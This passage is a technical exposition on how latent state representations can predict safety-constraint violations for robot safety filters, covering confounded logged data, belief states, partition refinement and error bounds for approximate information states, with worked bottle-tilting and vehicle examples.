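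*Shaking the foundations* (2021) uses "delusions" for cases where an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about its task. A filter could make a similar mistake by treating a proposed tilt as evidence that the bottle is empty. The forecast would then be reassuring only because someone had proposed the tilt.

### What randomised and recorded actions repair

One way to remove the confounding is to choose actions at random. If the operator tosses a coin to decide whether to tilt, heavy and light bottles are equally common among the tilts, and the recorded spill rate is 0.45. The latent state is still not sufficient, because it is the same for heavy and light bottles.

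Random actions can also take a lot of work, since somebody has to tilt the heavy bottles and clean up. Rezende and colleagues add that a policy that ignores the state may need an enormous amount of data to reach interesting situations. Bowling, McCracken and colleagues (2006) addressed the same problem for predictive state representations in *Learning predictive state representations using non-blind policies*. They corrected existing learning algorithms to work with data from policies that react to observations, with separate corrections for known and unknown policies, and found that well-chosen reactive exploration needed significantly less data.

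Another remedy, called backdoor adjustment, is to record what the operator based the decision on and adjust for it. Suppose he follows the scale nine times in ten and does the opposite the rest of the time, chosen at random. The spill rate per tilt is $0.9 \times 0.18 + 0.1 \times 0.72 = 0.234$, still far below the rate for a controller that always tilts. But if the recording includes the scale readings, we can separate the tilts after heavy readings from those after light ones and find spill rates of 0.72 and 0.18. Weighting these by how often each reading occurs gives the correct rate of 0.45.

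The scale reading is unnecessary if the recording includes the action the operator intended before the random change. Among bottles he intended to hold, those that were tilted spill with probability 0.72. Rezende and colleagues propose this kind of solution for artificial agents. An agent's designers can record any variable between its internal state and its action, provided that the state affects the action only through that variable.

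Backdoor adjustment works only if every action sometimes occurs after every reading. The original operator never tilted a heavy bottle, so even a perfect recording of his work can't show what would have happened if he had. The recording would look the same if a hidden latch closed the lid whenever the scale read "heavy", making a spill impossible.

Aryan proves that if two possible systems produce the same histories but respond differently to an action, any shared forecast must be wrong for at least one of them by at least half the difference between their outcome probabilities. The probability of a spill after a heavy reading is 0 with the latch and 0.72 without it, so every forecast is off by at least 0.36 in one case. Somebody would have to test a tilt or inspect the lid to find out which case is real.

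Sometimes nobody recorded the information the operator used, but other recorded quantities are correlated with it. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses such proxy variables to recover the expected reward of a policy when important context is missing. For the bottle, the effort of the gripper's motor might be a proxy for its weight. The method depends on mathematical conditions relating the proxies to the missing context, so an arbitrary extra sensor won't necessarily help.

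### Fixed plans and policies that react

The definition of sufficiency covers only action sequences fixed in advance, called open-loop sequences. A robot that uses the scale reading follows a closed-loop policy, where each action depends on what it has observed so far. A latent state can be sufficient for every open-loop sequence and still be insufficient for a simple closed-loop policy.

Suppose two robots are each holding a bottle that is filled with probability 0.5. Each robot has tested its scale on known weights. One robot's history shows that its scale is right with probability 0.8, while the other's shows that its scale reads "heavy" or "light" at random.

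Under any fixed plan, the two robots have the same risk despite their different scales. Weighing doesn't change the bottle, and a fixed plan doesn't use the reading, so only the tilts matter. The probability of a spill is 0.45 with one tilt and 0.495 with two. A latent state that contains only "not spilled, filled with probability 0.5" therefore gives correct spill probabilities for every action sequence of any length.

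If both robots follow the policy "weigh, and tilt only if the reading is light", a spill requires a filled bottle, a light reading and a tilt that spills. The probability of a spill is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ with the working scale and $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.225$ with the broken scale.

| Probability | Working scale | Broken scale |
|---|---|---|
| The scale reads "heavy" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
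| It reads "heavy" and a tilt would spill | 0.36 | 0.225 |
| It reads "light" and a tilt would spill | 0.09 | 0.225 |
| Spill if the robot weighs and always tilts | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Spill if the robot weighs and tilts only after "light" | 0.09 | 0.225 |

If the two histories are equally common and share a latent state, the best forecast of this policy's risk is about 0.16. A filter with a limit of 0.2 would approve the policy for both robots, including the one with a risk of 0.225. A filter that checked only fixed plans would reject "weigh, then tilt" for both, even though one of them could use its scale to reduce the risk to 0.09.

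The two robots differ in how the scale's reading correlates with a spill. Separate predictions of the next reading and the risk of a tilt miss this difference, because each scale reads "heavy" half the time and tilting regardless of the reading is equally risky for both robots. A latent state for closed-loop use must therefore give the joint probabilities of future predicate values and the observations that the policy will react to.

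If it gives these joint probabilities correctly for every fixed action sequence, it also gives the correct risk for every policy that uses only the latent state and later observations. To see why, let $o$, $c$ and $a$ stand for the observations, predicate values and actions in one possible future. Under a policy $\pi$, the probability of that future is

$$P^\pi(o, c, a \mid h_t) = P(o, c \mid h_t, \mathrm{do}(a)) \times \prod_k \pi(a_k \mid z_t, \text{observations and actions since } t).$$

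The product is the probability that the policy chooses these actions after these observations. It is the same for two histories with the same latent state. If the other factor is also the same, each future has the same probability after either history, and adding up the probabilities of the futures that contain a violation gives the same risk.

The policy must not use earlier history that the latent state omits, or the robot could choose different actions after two histories with the same latent state. Aryan imposes the same restriction. The requirement also depends on what the policy observes. A latent state for predicting spills can omit the tablecloth's pattern only if no policy under consideration reacts to it.

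*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives a one-step condition for predicting observations, which must hold after every history and action. Bisimulation also compares systems step by step and can distinguish systems whose open-loop predictions are identical.

The filters described earlier need different kinds of predictions. The value function of Nakamura and colleagues chooses the best action again at each future latent state, so it assumes the robot reacts to what it observes. Model-predictive shielding checks a fixed chunk of actions, so open-loop predictions can be enough if the fallback plan is also fixed. In the bear example, fixed plans for the forest earn at most 0.25, while a policy that looks at the bear first earns 0.5. Rezende and colleagues therefore recommend intervening on the policy rather than on individual actions.

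### Weaker requirements and the questions they answer

An engineer may not need a correct forecast for every possible action sequence. The robot will never tilt the same bottle a thousand times, and its motors can't carry out every movement that one could write down. A weaker requirement can allow a much smaller latent state, but it also limits which safety questions the engineer can answer from that state.

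| Actions covered | Safety question |
|---|---|
| All sequences within the hardware's limits | How likely is a violation under anything this machine can do? |
| All sequences of at most $n$ steps | How likely is a violation within $n$ steps? |
| Any next action, then a fixed backup policy | Can the robot try this action and still retreat safely? |
| All policies in a declared class | How risky are the controllers we intend to use? |
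| The logging policy only | How risky is it to continue as before? |

Limits on the inputs can make many states equivalent. For the pan with the 72 °C limit, if the hotplate can add at most one degree per step, one latent state can represent every temperature up to 62 °C when predicting ten steps ahead. If the hotplate can add three degrees per step, that range ends at 42 °C. A latent state designed for the weaker hotplate can therefore become insufficient when it is replaced with the stronger one, even if the encoder stays the same.

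A finite horizon is useful when the danger would become apparent within that time. It can miss a violation that is already unavoidable but will happen after the horizon ends. Checking again at every step helps only if the robot still has a safe action sequence when the violation falls within the horizon.

A fixed backup policy addresses this more directly. Suppose the robot's backup is to hold the bottle forever. The filter then needs forecasts for only three futures, in which the robot weighs, tilts or holds once and then keeps holding. The latent state must still separate heavy from light readings, because tilting once and then holding causes a spill with probability 0.72 or 0.18, depending on the reading. But it no longer has to show whether the scale works, because the backup never uses another reading.

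This requirement is often the most suitable for a filter, which decides whether the next action is acceptable. However, the filter may reject an action from which a better backup could have recovered. If the backup reacts to observations, the requirement becomes closed-loop again. Retraining a learned backup may also change what the latent state needs to preserve.

Restricting the requirement to a class of policies is complicated because several true states can share one latent state, and how often each occurs there depends on the policy that led to it. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem and gives an example in which a transition has probability 0.5 given the latent state and action, but is certain given one more step of history. In that example, the history needed to predict a transition can be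 arbitrarily long.

Allen and colleagues argue that full bisimulation can be too strong because it covers policies that an agent may never use. A version for a single policy can be too weak because it has to change whenever the policy does. They choose an intermediate class, which contains all policies that behave identically in true states with the same latent state. This class covers a controller that sees only the latent state, but not a human operator or a separate controller that sees the original images and can react to details that the encoder dropped.

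The choice of policy class also affects how well the robot can perform. Sinha and Mahajan show that when a latent state is not an information state, a policy that changes over time can do better than one that doesn't, and a randomized policy can do better than a deterministic one. In one example with no useful observations, the best policy that stays the same over time chooses one of two actions with probability about 0.39. When the latent state is an information state, neither randomizing nor changing over time helps. If the latent state is insufficient, an engineer who considers only simple, deterministic policies might therefore exclude the safest policy available.

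A safety filter also changes the policy. When it replaces an action, the robot may enter situations that neither the original controller nor the backup would have reached alone. Engineers who want to rely on a restricted class of policies therefore need to include the controller with its filter attached. Recordings of the controller alone can't show whether the latent state is sufficient for that combination.

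## Belief states and the smallest state that one predicate needs

A belief state gives the probability of each true state, given the history:

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid h_t).$$

If the robot's model of the world is correct, the belief state is sufficient to predict violations of every safety predicate. A smaller latent state can predict violations of one predicate equally well, but it may be useless for predicting violations of another predicate added later.

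*The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2024) credits belief states to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) compares decision-making under partial observability to the problem of a frog jumping between lily pads in fog. The frog isn't certain which pad it is on, but it can gather information before it jumps.

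### Updating the belief

Suppose the robot has belief $b$ after history $h$, takes action $a$ and observes $o$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each new state $s'$:

$$P(s' \mid h, a, o) = \frac{P(o \mid s', h, a)\,P(s' \mid h, a)}{P(o \mid h, a)}.$$

The observation depends only on the new state and the action, so $P(o \mid s', h, a)$ is the same as $P(o \mid s', a)$. The new state depends only on the old state and the action, so $P(s' \mid h, a)$ is a sum over the old states, weighted by the belief. Together these give the belief update:

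$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o \mid s', a)\sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{x} P(o \mid x, a)\sum_s P(x \mid s, a)\, b(s)}.$$

The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The history no longer appears, so the robot can compute the new belief from the old belief, the action and the observation. As Lambrechts notes, it can then discard the history.

The old belief is the right weight only if the choice of action gives no information about the state beyond the history. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, assume policies that use only the history, and point out that conditioning on the past actions then makes the belief independent of the policy. An operator who secretly looked inside the bottles would violate this assumption, and the contents would again confound his actions.

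Now take a bottle that is filled with probability 0.8 after a heavy reading, and suppose the robot tilts it. Before the camera image arrives, the probability of a spill is 0.72. The probability that the bottle was filled and didn't spill is 0.08, and the probability that it was empty is 0.2. If the image shows no spill, only the last two cases remain, and the probability that the bottle is filled becomes

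$$\frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.2} \approx 0.286.$$

Another tilt would spill with probability $0.9 \times 0.286 \approx 0.257$. After a light reading, the same calculation gives a belief of about 0.024 and a spill probability of about 0.022.

| Latest event | Filled, if the first reading was heavy | Next tilt spills | Filled, if the first reading was light | Next tilt spills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
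| Tilt without a spill | 0.286 | 0.257 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Another reading, "heavy" | 0.615 | 0.554 | 0.091 | 0.082 |

Each heavy reading multiplies the odds of "filled" against "empty" by 4, each light reading divides them by 4, and each tilt without a spill divides them by 10. The order of the readings and tilts doesn't affect the final odds, just as the order of tosses made no difference for the coin.

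### Why a correct belief is sufficient

Let $F$ be any future event that we can describe in terms of true states and observations, such as "the scale reads heavy and the liquid then spills". Fix a sequence of actions $a$. Once we know the present true state, the history tells us nothing more about $F$, because the world is Markov. Averaging over the present states gives

$$P(F \mid h_t, \mathrm{do}(a)) = \sum_s P(F \mid s_t = s, \mathrm{do}(a))\; b_t(s).$$

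The history affects the right-hand side only through the belief. Two histories with the same belief therefore give every future event the same probability. A safety predicate is a function of the true state, so each pattern of its future values is one of these events. So the belief state is predictively sufficient over any number of steps. The predicate is also decodable, because the probability that the current state is unsafe is the sum of $b_t(s)$ over the unsafe states.

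Since $F$ can include observations, the belief also gives the joint probabilities needed for policies that react to the robot's observations. It therefore gives the correct risk for every policy that uses only the belief and later observations. If a policy also depends on older history, the belief still determines the risk, given the rule the policy will follow from now on.

The condition of the scale is part of the true state because it affects later observations, so a full belief state includes it. The robot with a working scale and the robot with a broken one therefore have different belief states. They are not a counterexample, even though they agree about the bottle and face different risks if they tilt only after a light reading.

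The proof assumes that the model is correct. Monahan explicitly makes the same assumption, that everything in a POMDP except the current state is known. Suppose the model assumes the scale is right with probability 0.8, but its readings are actually random. After two heavy readings, the computed spill probability is about 0.85, while the real one is still 0.45. An engineer who is unsure about the scale can add its accuracy to the state, but this makes the belief larger.

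The starting belief can also be wrong. Kara and Yüksel review conditions for filter stability, which means that a wrong starting belief approaches the correct one as observations accumulate. In one theorem, the expected gap after each step is at most

$$\alpha = (1 - \delta_T)(2 - \delta_Q)$$

times the previous gap. Here $\delta_T$ measures how much the possible next states overlap when the system starts from different states, and $\delta_Q$ measures the same for observations. Both range from 0, for no overlap, to 1. The gap shrinks reliably if $\alpha$ is below 1. A filled bottle never becomes empty by itself, so $\delta_T = 0$ when the robot only weighs it. The scale has $\delta_Q = 0.4$, which makes $\alpha = 1.6$, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Repeated weighing does still correct a wrong starting belief, unless that belief gave the truth a probability of zero. A robot that starts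 with a probability of zero for "filled" will keep it at zero however often the scale reads "heavy".

The proof also requires the predicate to be a function of the modelled state. If a safety rule forbids spilling liquid on a person's hand and the model contains no hands, the belief gives no probability for a violation, however accurate the inference about the bottle is.

### The cost of keeping a belief

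A belief over $N$ states has $N - 1$ independent numbers. Ten hidden yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 possible states, so a belief over them requires 1,023 numbers. Monahan notes that planning also becomes harder, because it requires a rule over a continuous range of beliefs instead of a table with one best action for each state. A robot that plans for the worst case, rather than using probabilities, can track just the set of states that are still possible.

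*The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) shows that when a finite number of decisions remain, the best expected payoff is a convex, piecewise linear function of the belief. Each plan has an expected payoff in each true state. Its payoff given a belief is the average of these, weighted by the probability of each state, so it is linear in the belief. The best payoff at any belief is the maximum of these linear functions.

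Suppose the robot earns one point for tilting a bottle and loses two if it spills. It can weigh the bottle once before deciding. Let $b$ be the probability that the bottle is filled.

| Plan | Expected payoff | Best plan when $b$ is |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt at once | $1 - 1.8b$ | Below about 0.24 |
| Weigh, then tilt only if the reading is light | $0.8 - 0.96b$ | Between about 0.24 and 0.83 |
| Hold | $0$ | Above about 0.83 |

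The robot can choose a plan knowing only which of the three ranges contains $b$, but it needs the exact value of $b$ to forecast a spill. A latent state can therefore be detailed enough for acting well and still too coarse for predicting a violation.

A robot seldom has a correct model from which to compute its belief, so Avalos and colleagues tried to learn the belief update. Their method, the Wasserstein Belief Updater, requires the true state during training, which a simulator or extra laboratory sensors can supply. It learns a latent model of the environment and trains a network to take the current belief over that model's states, an action and an observation, and output the belief that Bayes' rule would give. The policy uses this belief, but training the policy for reward does not change the belief network.

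The team compared this method with a standard recurrent agent and an earlier method for learning beliefs, using five training runs of each. In one task, the agent had to name the suit of a card shown eight steps earlier, and only the new method showed that it could remember the suit. When a cart-pole task hid the velocities, the recurrent agent learned faster, but the new method eventually matched it. The new method also earned the highest rewards in a version of Space Invaders that hid the aliens' direction of movement.

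Avalos and colleagues prove that if the training losses are small, expected returns in the learned model are close on average to those in the real environment. An engineer could apply this to safety by setting the reward to −1 for each violation. The bound would then cover the expected number of violations, with later violations counting for less. But the average is over histories that the agent's own policy produces, so the bound guarantees little about actions the policy never takes. A second theorem, about histories with similar learned beliefs, has an error term that grows as those histories become rarer. Histories that lead up to an accident may be very rare, so this bound could be too loose to help with them.

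### What one predicate needs

For a single predicate $c$, call two histories $h$ and $h'$ equivalent if

$$P(c_t, \dots, c_{t+n} \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(c_t, \dots, c_{t+n} \mid h', \mathrm{do}(a))$$

for every number of steps $n$ and every action sequence $a$. The present value $c_t$ is in the list, so equivalent histories agree about the present as well as the future. A latent state that is sufficient for $c$ and makes it decodable must separate histories that are not equivalent. It need not separate any others, so the smallest such state has one value for each class of equivalent histories.

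In the bottle example, this doesn't make the state any smaller before a spill, because two different beliefs about the bottle's contents give different risks for the next tilt. After a spill, all histories are equivalent, because the liquid stays spilled and it no longer matters whether the bottle has anything left in it.

Computer scientists use the same idea to find the smallest automaton for a task. An automaton reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. Two strings are equivalent if every continuation leads to the same result after either string. The smallest deterministic automaton has one state for each class of equivalent strings.

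Littman, Sutton and Singh extended this idea to systems with actions and chance by introducing predictive state representations in *Predictive Representations of State* (2001). The state is a list of probabilities for selected tests, and in the linear version the probability of any other test is a weighted sum of those on the list. They showed that the list needs no more entries than the smallest POMDP for the system has states. If only one predicate matters, the tests need to cover only its values, so the list can be shorter.

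Suppose a full bottle has a hidden valve. If the valve is open, each tilt spills liquid with probability 0.9, and if it is shut, nothing spills. The valve can also be unsettled, in which case it becomes permanently open or shut at the next step, with equal probability. A robot that is certain the valve is unsettled faces the same risk under every fixed plan as one that assigns probability 0.5 each to "open" and "shut". The robots have different beliefs, but one number, the probability that the next tilt spills, determines all later risks for both.

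A robot also has to update its latent state, which can require finer distinctions. The robot with the working scale and the robot with the broken one are equivalent under the definition because every fixed plan is equally risky for both. But if each weighs its bottle and gets a heavy reading, the risk of a tilt becomes 0.72 for one and 0.45 for the other. If the two robots shared a latent state, the same reading could not lead to both risks. The latent state must therefore also separate histories whose forecasts differ after the same further actions and observations. This problem does not arise for automata, because equivalent strings remain equivalent when the same symbol is added to both.

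### A vehicle near an edge

When the set of true states is finite, an algorithm called partition refinement can find which of them a predicate needs to distinguish. For example, a vehicle might be 1, 2 or 3 cells from an edge, with brakes that either work or have failed and paint that is red or blue. These 12 states and a "fallen" state make 13. The vehicle's two actions are "go", which moves it one cell towards the edge, and "stop", which does so only if the brakes have failed. Moving forward from the last cell makes it fall, and it stays fallen. The brakes and the paint never change.

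For the predicate "fallen", the algorithm starts with two classes of states, fallen and not fallen. In each round, it splits any class that contains two states from which the same action leads to different classes. It stops when a round splits no class.

| Round | Classes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Fallen; all other states | 2 |
| 1 | Fallen; 1 cell with working brakes; 1 cell with failed brakes; all states at 2 or 3 cells | 4 |
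| 2 | As before, but with 2 cells and working brakes, 2 cells and failed brakes, and all states at 3 cells now separate | 6 |
| 3 | As before, but with working and failed brakes at 3 cells now separate | 7 |

In round 1, for example, "stop" leads to a fall from the last cell only if the brakes have failed. A fourth round changes nothing. The final classes depend on position and brakes, but not on paint.

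A latent state can have the right number of values and still omit information needed for the forecast. A latent state that contained position and paint would also have seven values, but it would give the same forecast for "stop" whether or not the brakes worked. Brakes matter even three cells from the edge, where no action can cause a fall in the next two steps.

The number of classes also depends on whether the definition includes the predicate's present value. A vehicle in the last cell with failed brakes will fall at the next step whatever it does, so it has the same future predicate values as a vehicle that has already fallen. If we drop the present value, these two classes merge and six remain. The forecasts are still perfect, but we can no longer tell from the latent state whether the vehicle has already fallen.

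If the sensors can't show whether the brakes work, a filter has to use probabilities. For a vehicle that hasn't fallen, a belief over the 12 true states requires 11 numbers, while a belief over the six remaining classes requires only five. The smaller belief updates correctly if the observations depend only on the class. Suppose instead that failed brakes are more common in red vehicles. The first image of red paint should raise the probability of failed brakes, but a second image of the same paint should not raise it again. A filter that updates only the class probabilities would count each image as new evidence.

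### Position and velocity

For linear systems, matrix algebra can do the work of partition refinement. Suppose a vehicle on a straight track has position $p$ and velocity $v$, and an action sets its acceleration $a$. In steps of one second, a simple model is

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t.$$

Control engineers call this a double integrator. The predicate marks the vehicle as unsafe once its position passes the edge, so position alone is enough to decode it. But suppose two vehicles are both 2 metres from the edge, one at rest and the other moving towards it at 3 metres per second. If neither accelerates, after one second the first is still 2 metres from the edge and the other is 1 metre past it.

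The observability matrix shows this in general. Let $F = (1 \;\; 0)$ select the position from the state, and let $A$ be the matrix that advances the state by one step without acceleration. Stacking the present position on top of the next one gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} F \\ FA \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has rank 2, so the two positions determine both $p$ and $v$. A latent state that predicts future positions must therefore contain velocity as well as position.

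A threshold shows only which side of the edge the vehicle is on, but if acceleration is unlimited, the state must still distinguish any two vehicles that differ in position or velocity. If two such vehicles receive the same accelerations, the gap between them after $n$ steps is the initial gap in position plus $n$ times the initial gap in velocity. This can be zero for at most one value of $n$, so they are in different places at step 2 or step 3. A suitable acceleration can shift both so that the edge lies between them and only one violates the constraint.

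Bounded accelerations and a finite horizon can make that test impossible. If the vehicle's current speed is at most 5 metres per second and its acceleration is at most 1 metre per second squared, it can travel no more than 95 metres in ten steps. A ten-step forecast can therefore use one latent value for every such state more than 95 metres from the edge. On the grid, a two-step horizon stops the refinement at six classes, because whether the brakes work at three cells makes no difference within two steps.

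A variable that never affects position, such as the cabin temperature, is the linear counterpart of paint. If we add it to the state, the observability matrix for position still has rank 2, so the latent state can omit it. A related property, functional observability, concerns whether the sensors supply what the predicate needs. A linear function of the state is functionally observable if the measurements over time, together with the known actions, determine it, even if they don't determine the whole state. Engineers test this by building the observability matrix for the sensors and adding the function as another row. If the rank doesn't increase, the function is functionally observable. A position sensor passes this test for both position and velocity, but a speedometer fails it for position because its readings don't show where the vehicle started.

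### When somebody adds another constraint

Suppose an engineer has built the seven-value latent state to predict falls, and somebody then adds a rule that red vehicles must also stay out of the last cell. For a vehicle two cells from the edge with working brakes, "go" now causes a violation if the vehicle is red but not if it is blue. The latent state doesn't include colour, so the forecast from it is the same for both vehicles, and is 0.5 if the colours are equally common.

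A predicate that counts a state as unsafe if the vehicle has fallen, or if it is red and in the last cell, also needs exactly seven classes. These classes group the states differently, because a red vehicle counts as one cell closer to the edge than a blue one. Forecasting falls separately from breaches of the red-vehicle rule requires all 13 states, so two predicates that each need a small latent state can together need the entire true state.

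Training can unintentionally remove information in this way. Lambrechts describes experiments with recurrent networks trained to earn reward. As training went on, the networks' internal states contained more information about the belief over task-relevant variables, and networks with more of this information tended to perform better. The belief over irrelevant variables did not appear in the internal states. This is efficient if the reward covers everything the engineer cares about, but a safety rule may depend on a variable that is irrelevant to the reward.

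In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) built a filter that accepts new constraints while the robot is in use. The user specifies a constraint with an image of what to avoid. In simulation, a car drove at a fixed 1 metre per second and could only steer. The unsafe region was a circle of half-metre radius centred on the position shown in the image. The team trained the world model on images and actions without failure labels, so the latent state was not specific to any one region.

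The team trained a small network, called a projector, to help judge whether the car was near the forbidden position. It converts latent states into a form in which the similarity between two states reflects the distance between their car positions. The filter used this form to define the unsafe region, but its value function and safety policy still received the full latent state. In tests from 250 starting states that were truly safe, the safety policy kept the car out of the region 92.4 per cent of the time. When the team replaced the full latent state with the projected form for both the current state and the constraint, the figure fell to 50.4 per cent.

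Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to missing state information such as the car's heading, which the projection omits because it preserves only what the similarity measure needs. At the car's speed and maximum steering rate, its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so if it is 10 centimetres outside the region and driving straight at the centre, it can't avoid entering. If it faces the other way from the same position, it can drive away. The car's position is enough to determine whether it is now in any region a user might choose, but not whether it can still stay out.

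Measuring similarity directly in the full latent state, without the projector, gave a safe rate of 83.6 per cent. The same state gave 92.4 per cent with the projector, so the likely problem is that distances in the latent state do not correspond to distances on the ground.

The team compared the adaptable filter with three fixed ones on a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table. Each fixed filter was trained for a different forbidden region. When the forbidden region lay between two of these training regions, only the adaptable filter detected it. The fixed filters failed because their classifiers and value functions were specific to the old regions, so their failure isn't evidence that the latent state lacked information. An engineer who expects the rules to change therefore has good reason to keep a general latent state and specialise the later parts of the filter.

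Agrawal and colleagues say that the adaptable filter handles only constraint images like those in the world model's training data, and that its projector needs detailed labels. The labels they used compared only positions, so a rule about the car's heading would need a new projector, but not a new world model as long as the latent state still contained the heading.

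## Approximate information states and errors in predicted violations

A trained latent state rarely gives exactly the same probabilities as the full history, so an engineer needs to know how much small errors at each step can distort the forecast for a long plan. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on how much reward an agent can lose by planning with an imperfect compression of its history. With a suitable choice of reward, the bound also applies to the probability of a violation.

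### The two conditions

A compression $z_t = \sigma(h_t)$ is an information state if it meets two conditions for every history and action. It must give the same expected reward for the next step as the history does, and the same probabilities for its own next value:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid h_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid z_t, a_t], \qquad P(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t).$$

The second condition makes it possible to chain one-step predictions together without returning to the history.

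An information state can be much simpler than a belief state. In one of the paper's examples, a machine wears out in stages, and its operator can see the current stage only by stopping the machine to inspect it. The stage after the last inspection or repair and the time since then together form an information state. The operator can keep track of these two values without knowing the wear rates, which are needed to compute a belief over the stages.

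An approximate information state consists of an encoder, a reward model $\hat r$ and latent dynamics $\hat p$ that satisfy

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R_t \mid h_t, a_t] - \hat r(z_t, a_t)\big| \le \varepsilon, \qquad d\big(P(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),\ \hat p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)\big) \le \delta$$

for every history and every action. The distance $d$ between two probability distributions comes from a chosen set of test functions. We average each function under both distributions and take the largest difference. If the test functions are all those with values between 0 and 1, the result is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. Another choice, functions whose slope is at most 1, gives the Wasserstein distance, which is small when the probability has to move only a short way.

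The two robots with a working and a broken scale show what the second condition adds. Suppose the latent state contains only whether there has been a spill and the probability that the bottle is filled. It gives the exact risk of the next tilt after every history, so $\varepsilon = 0$ for spills. But when the robots weigh their bottles, the stored probability changes from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 for the robot with the working scale and stays at 0.5 for the other. The two distributions of the next latent state don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1. Since both robots start from the same latent state, they share a single prediction, which must be at least 0.5 away from one of these distributions. Therefore $\delta$ is at least 0.5.

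Subramanian and colleagues also give an alternative to the second condition that is often easier to check. The encoder must update its latent state recursively, $z_{t+1} = \varphi(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$, and the latent state must predict the next observation to within $\delta$. If distance is measured in total variation, these two requirements imply the original condition with the same $\delta$, because applying the same function to two distributions can't increase the distance between them. The alternative is more demanding because the latent state must predict everything the sensors pick up.

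### The published bound

Let $V_t(h_t)$ be the best expected total reward from a history onward, and let $\hat V_t(z_t)$ be the value that the latent model gives for it. Subramanian and colleagues prove that these differ by at most $\alpha_t$, where

$$\alpha_t = \varepsilon + \rho(\hat V_{t+1})\,\delta + \alpha_{t+1}$$

and $\alpha$ is zero after the last step. The factor $\rho$ converts an error in the predicted distribution into an error in value. For total variation, it is the difference between the largest and smallest values of $\hat V$. For the Wasserstein distance, it is the steepest slope of $\hat V$.

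A policy that is best according to the latent model can be worse than the best policy by up to $2\alpha_t$, because the predicted value may be $\alpha_t$ too high for the chosen policy and $\alpha_t$ too low for the best one. A second theorem bounds the error in the predicted value of any given policy that chooses actions from the latent state, without the factor of 2. The policy can change over time, so the theorem covers action sequences fixed in advance. There is also a version for unlimited horizons, with later rewards discounted.

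### From reward to the probability of a violation

The second theorem can be applied to safety by setting the reward to 1 at the first violation, where the run ends, and 0 at every other step. The total reward over $n$ steps is 1 if there is a violation and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of a violation within $n$ steps. If the run continued and every violation earned a reward of 1, the total would be the number of violations, which could be much larger than 1 for a pan that repeatedly overheats.

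Choose a fixed action sequence or a policy that uses only the latent state. Let $r(h,a)$ be the probability that the first violation happens at the next step, and let $V_k(h)$ be the probability that it happens within the next $k$ steps. Then

$$V_k(h) = r(h,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{k-1}(h') \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a)\big], \qquad V_0 = 0,$$

where $h'$ is the history after one more action and observation. The latent model computes its forecast in the same way:

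$$\hat V_k(z) = \hat r(z,a) + \sum_{z'} \hat p(z' \mid z,a)\,\hat V_{k-1}(z').$$

If the sum is above 1, we replace it with 1, and if it is below 0, we replace it with 0. The true value is a probability, so this can only reduce the error. The argument also works when the robot can't observe violations. In that case, $r(h,a)$ is the probability, given the history, that a violation happens next and none has happened before.

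The claim is that the forecast over $n$ steps is wrong by at most

$$n\varepsilon + (n-1)\delta,$$

with $\delta$ measured in total variation. For one step, the error is the difference between $r$ and $\hat r$, which is at most $\varepsilon$. Now suppose the error over $k-1$ steps is at most $e_{k-1}$. The error over $k$ steps has three parts:

1. The model's estimate of the risk at the next step can be wrong by $\varepsilon$.
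2. After that step, the forecast for the remaining $k-1$ steps can be wrong by $e_{k-1}$. Averaging over the histories that could follow can't make this any larger.
3. The model averages $\hat V_{k-1}$ over its predicted latent states instead of the ones that really follow. Since $\hat V_{k-1}$ is between 0 and 1, this adds at most $\delta$.

So $e_k \le e_{k-1} + \varepsilon + \delta$. Since $e_1 = \varepsilon$ and each of the other $n-1$ steps adds at most $\varepsilon + \delta$, the claim follows. Subramanian and colleagues define total variation as twice the quantity used here, so their version has $\delta/2$ in place of $\delta$.

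If $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.001$ and the plan has 100 steps, the bound is $0.1 + 0.099 = 0.199$. With a forecast of 0.05, the true violation probability could be as high as 0.249. A robot that follows the policy with the lowest predicted risk could have a risk up to 0.398 above the lowest achievable.

Errors can come close to this bound. Suppose a vehicle is waiting in the last cell before the edge with working brakes. The brakes fail with probability 0.001 at each step, and the vehicle falls one step after they fail. The latent state records whether the brakes work, but the learned dynamics assume that working brakes never fail. The model predicts the risk of a fall at the next step exactly, so $\varepsilon = 0$, and its predictions of the next latent state are off by at most 0.001. But it predicts zero probability of a fall within 100 steps, when the true probability is $1 - 0.999^{99}$,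 or about 0.094. The bound on the error is 0.099.

The choice of distance matters a lot for continuous latent states. If the model predicts that the vehicle will be exactly 2.00 metres from the edge and it ends up at exactly 2.01 metres, the total variation distance is 1 because the two distributions don't overlap, which makes the bound useless. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.01 metres, but the bound multiplies it by the steepest slope of the predicted risk. If that risk rises from 0 to 1 over 5 centimetres near the edge, the slope is 20 per metre, and an error of 1 centimetre adds 0.2 to the bound at every step.

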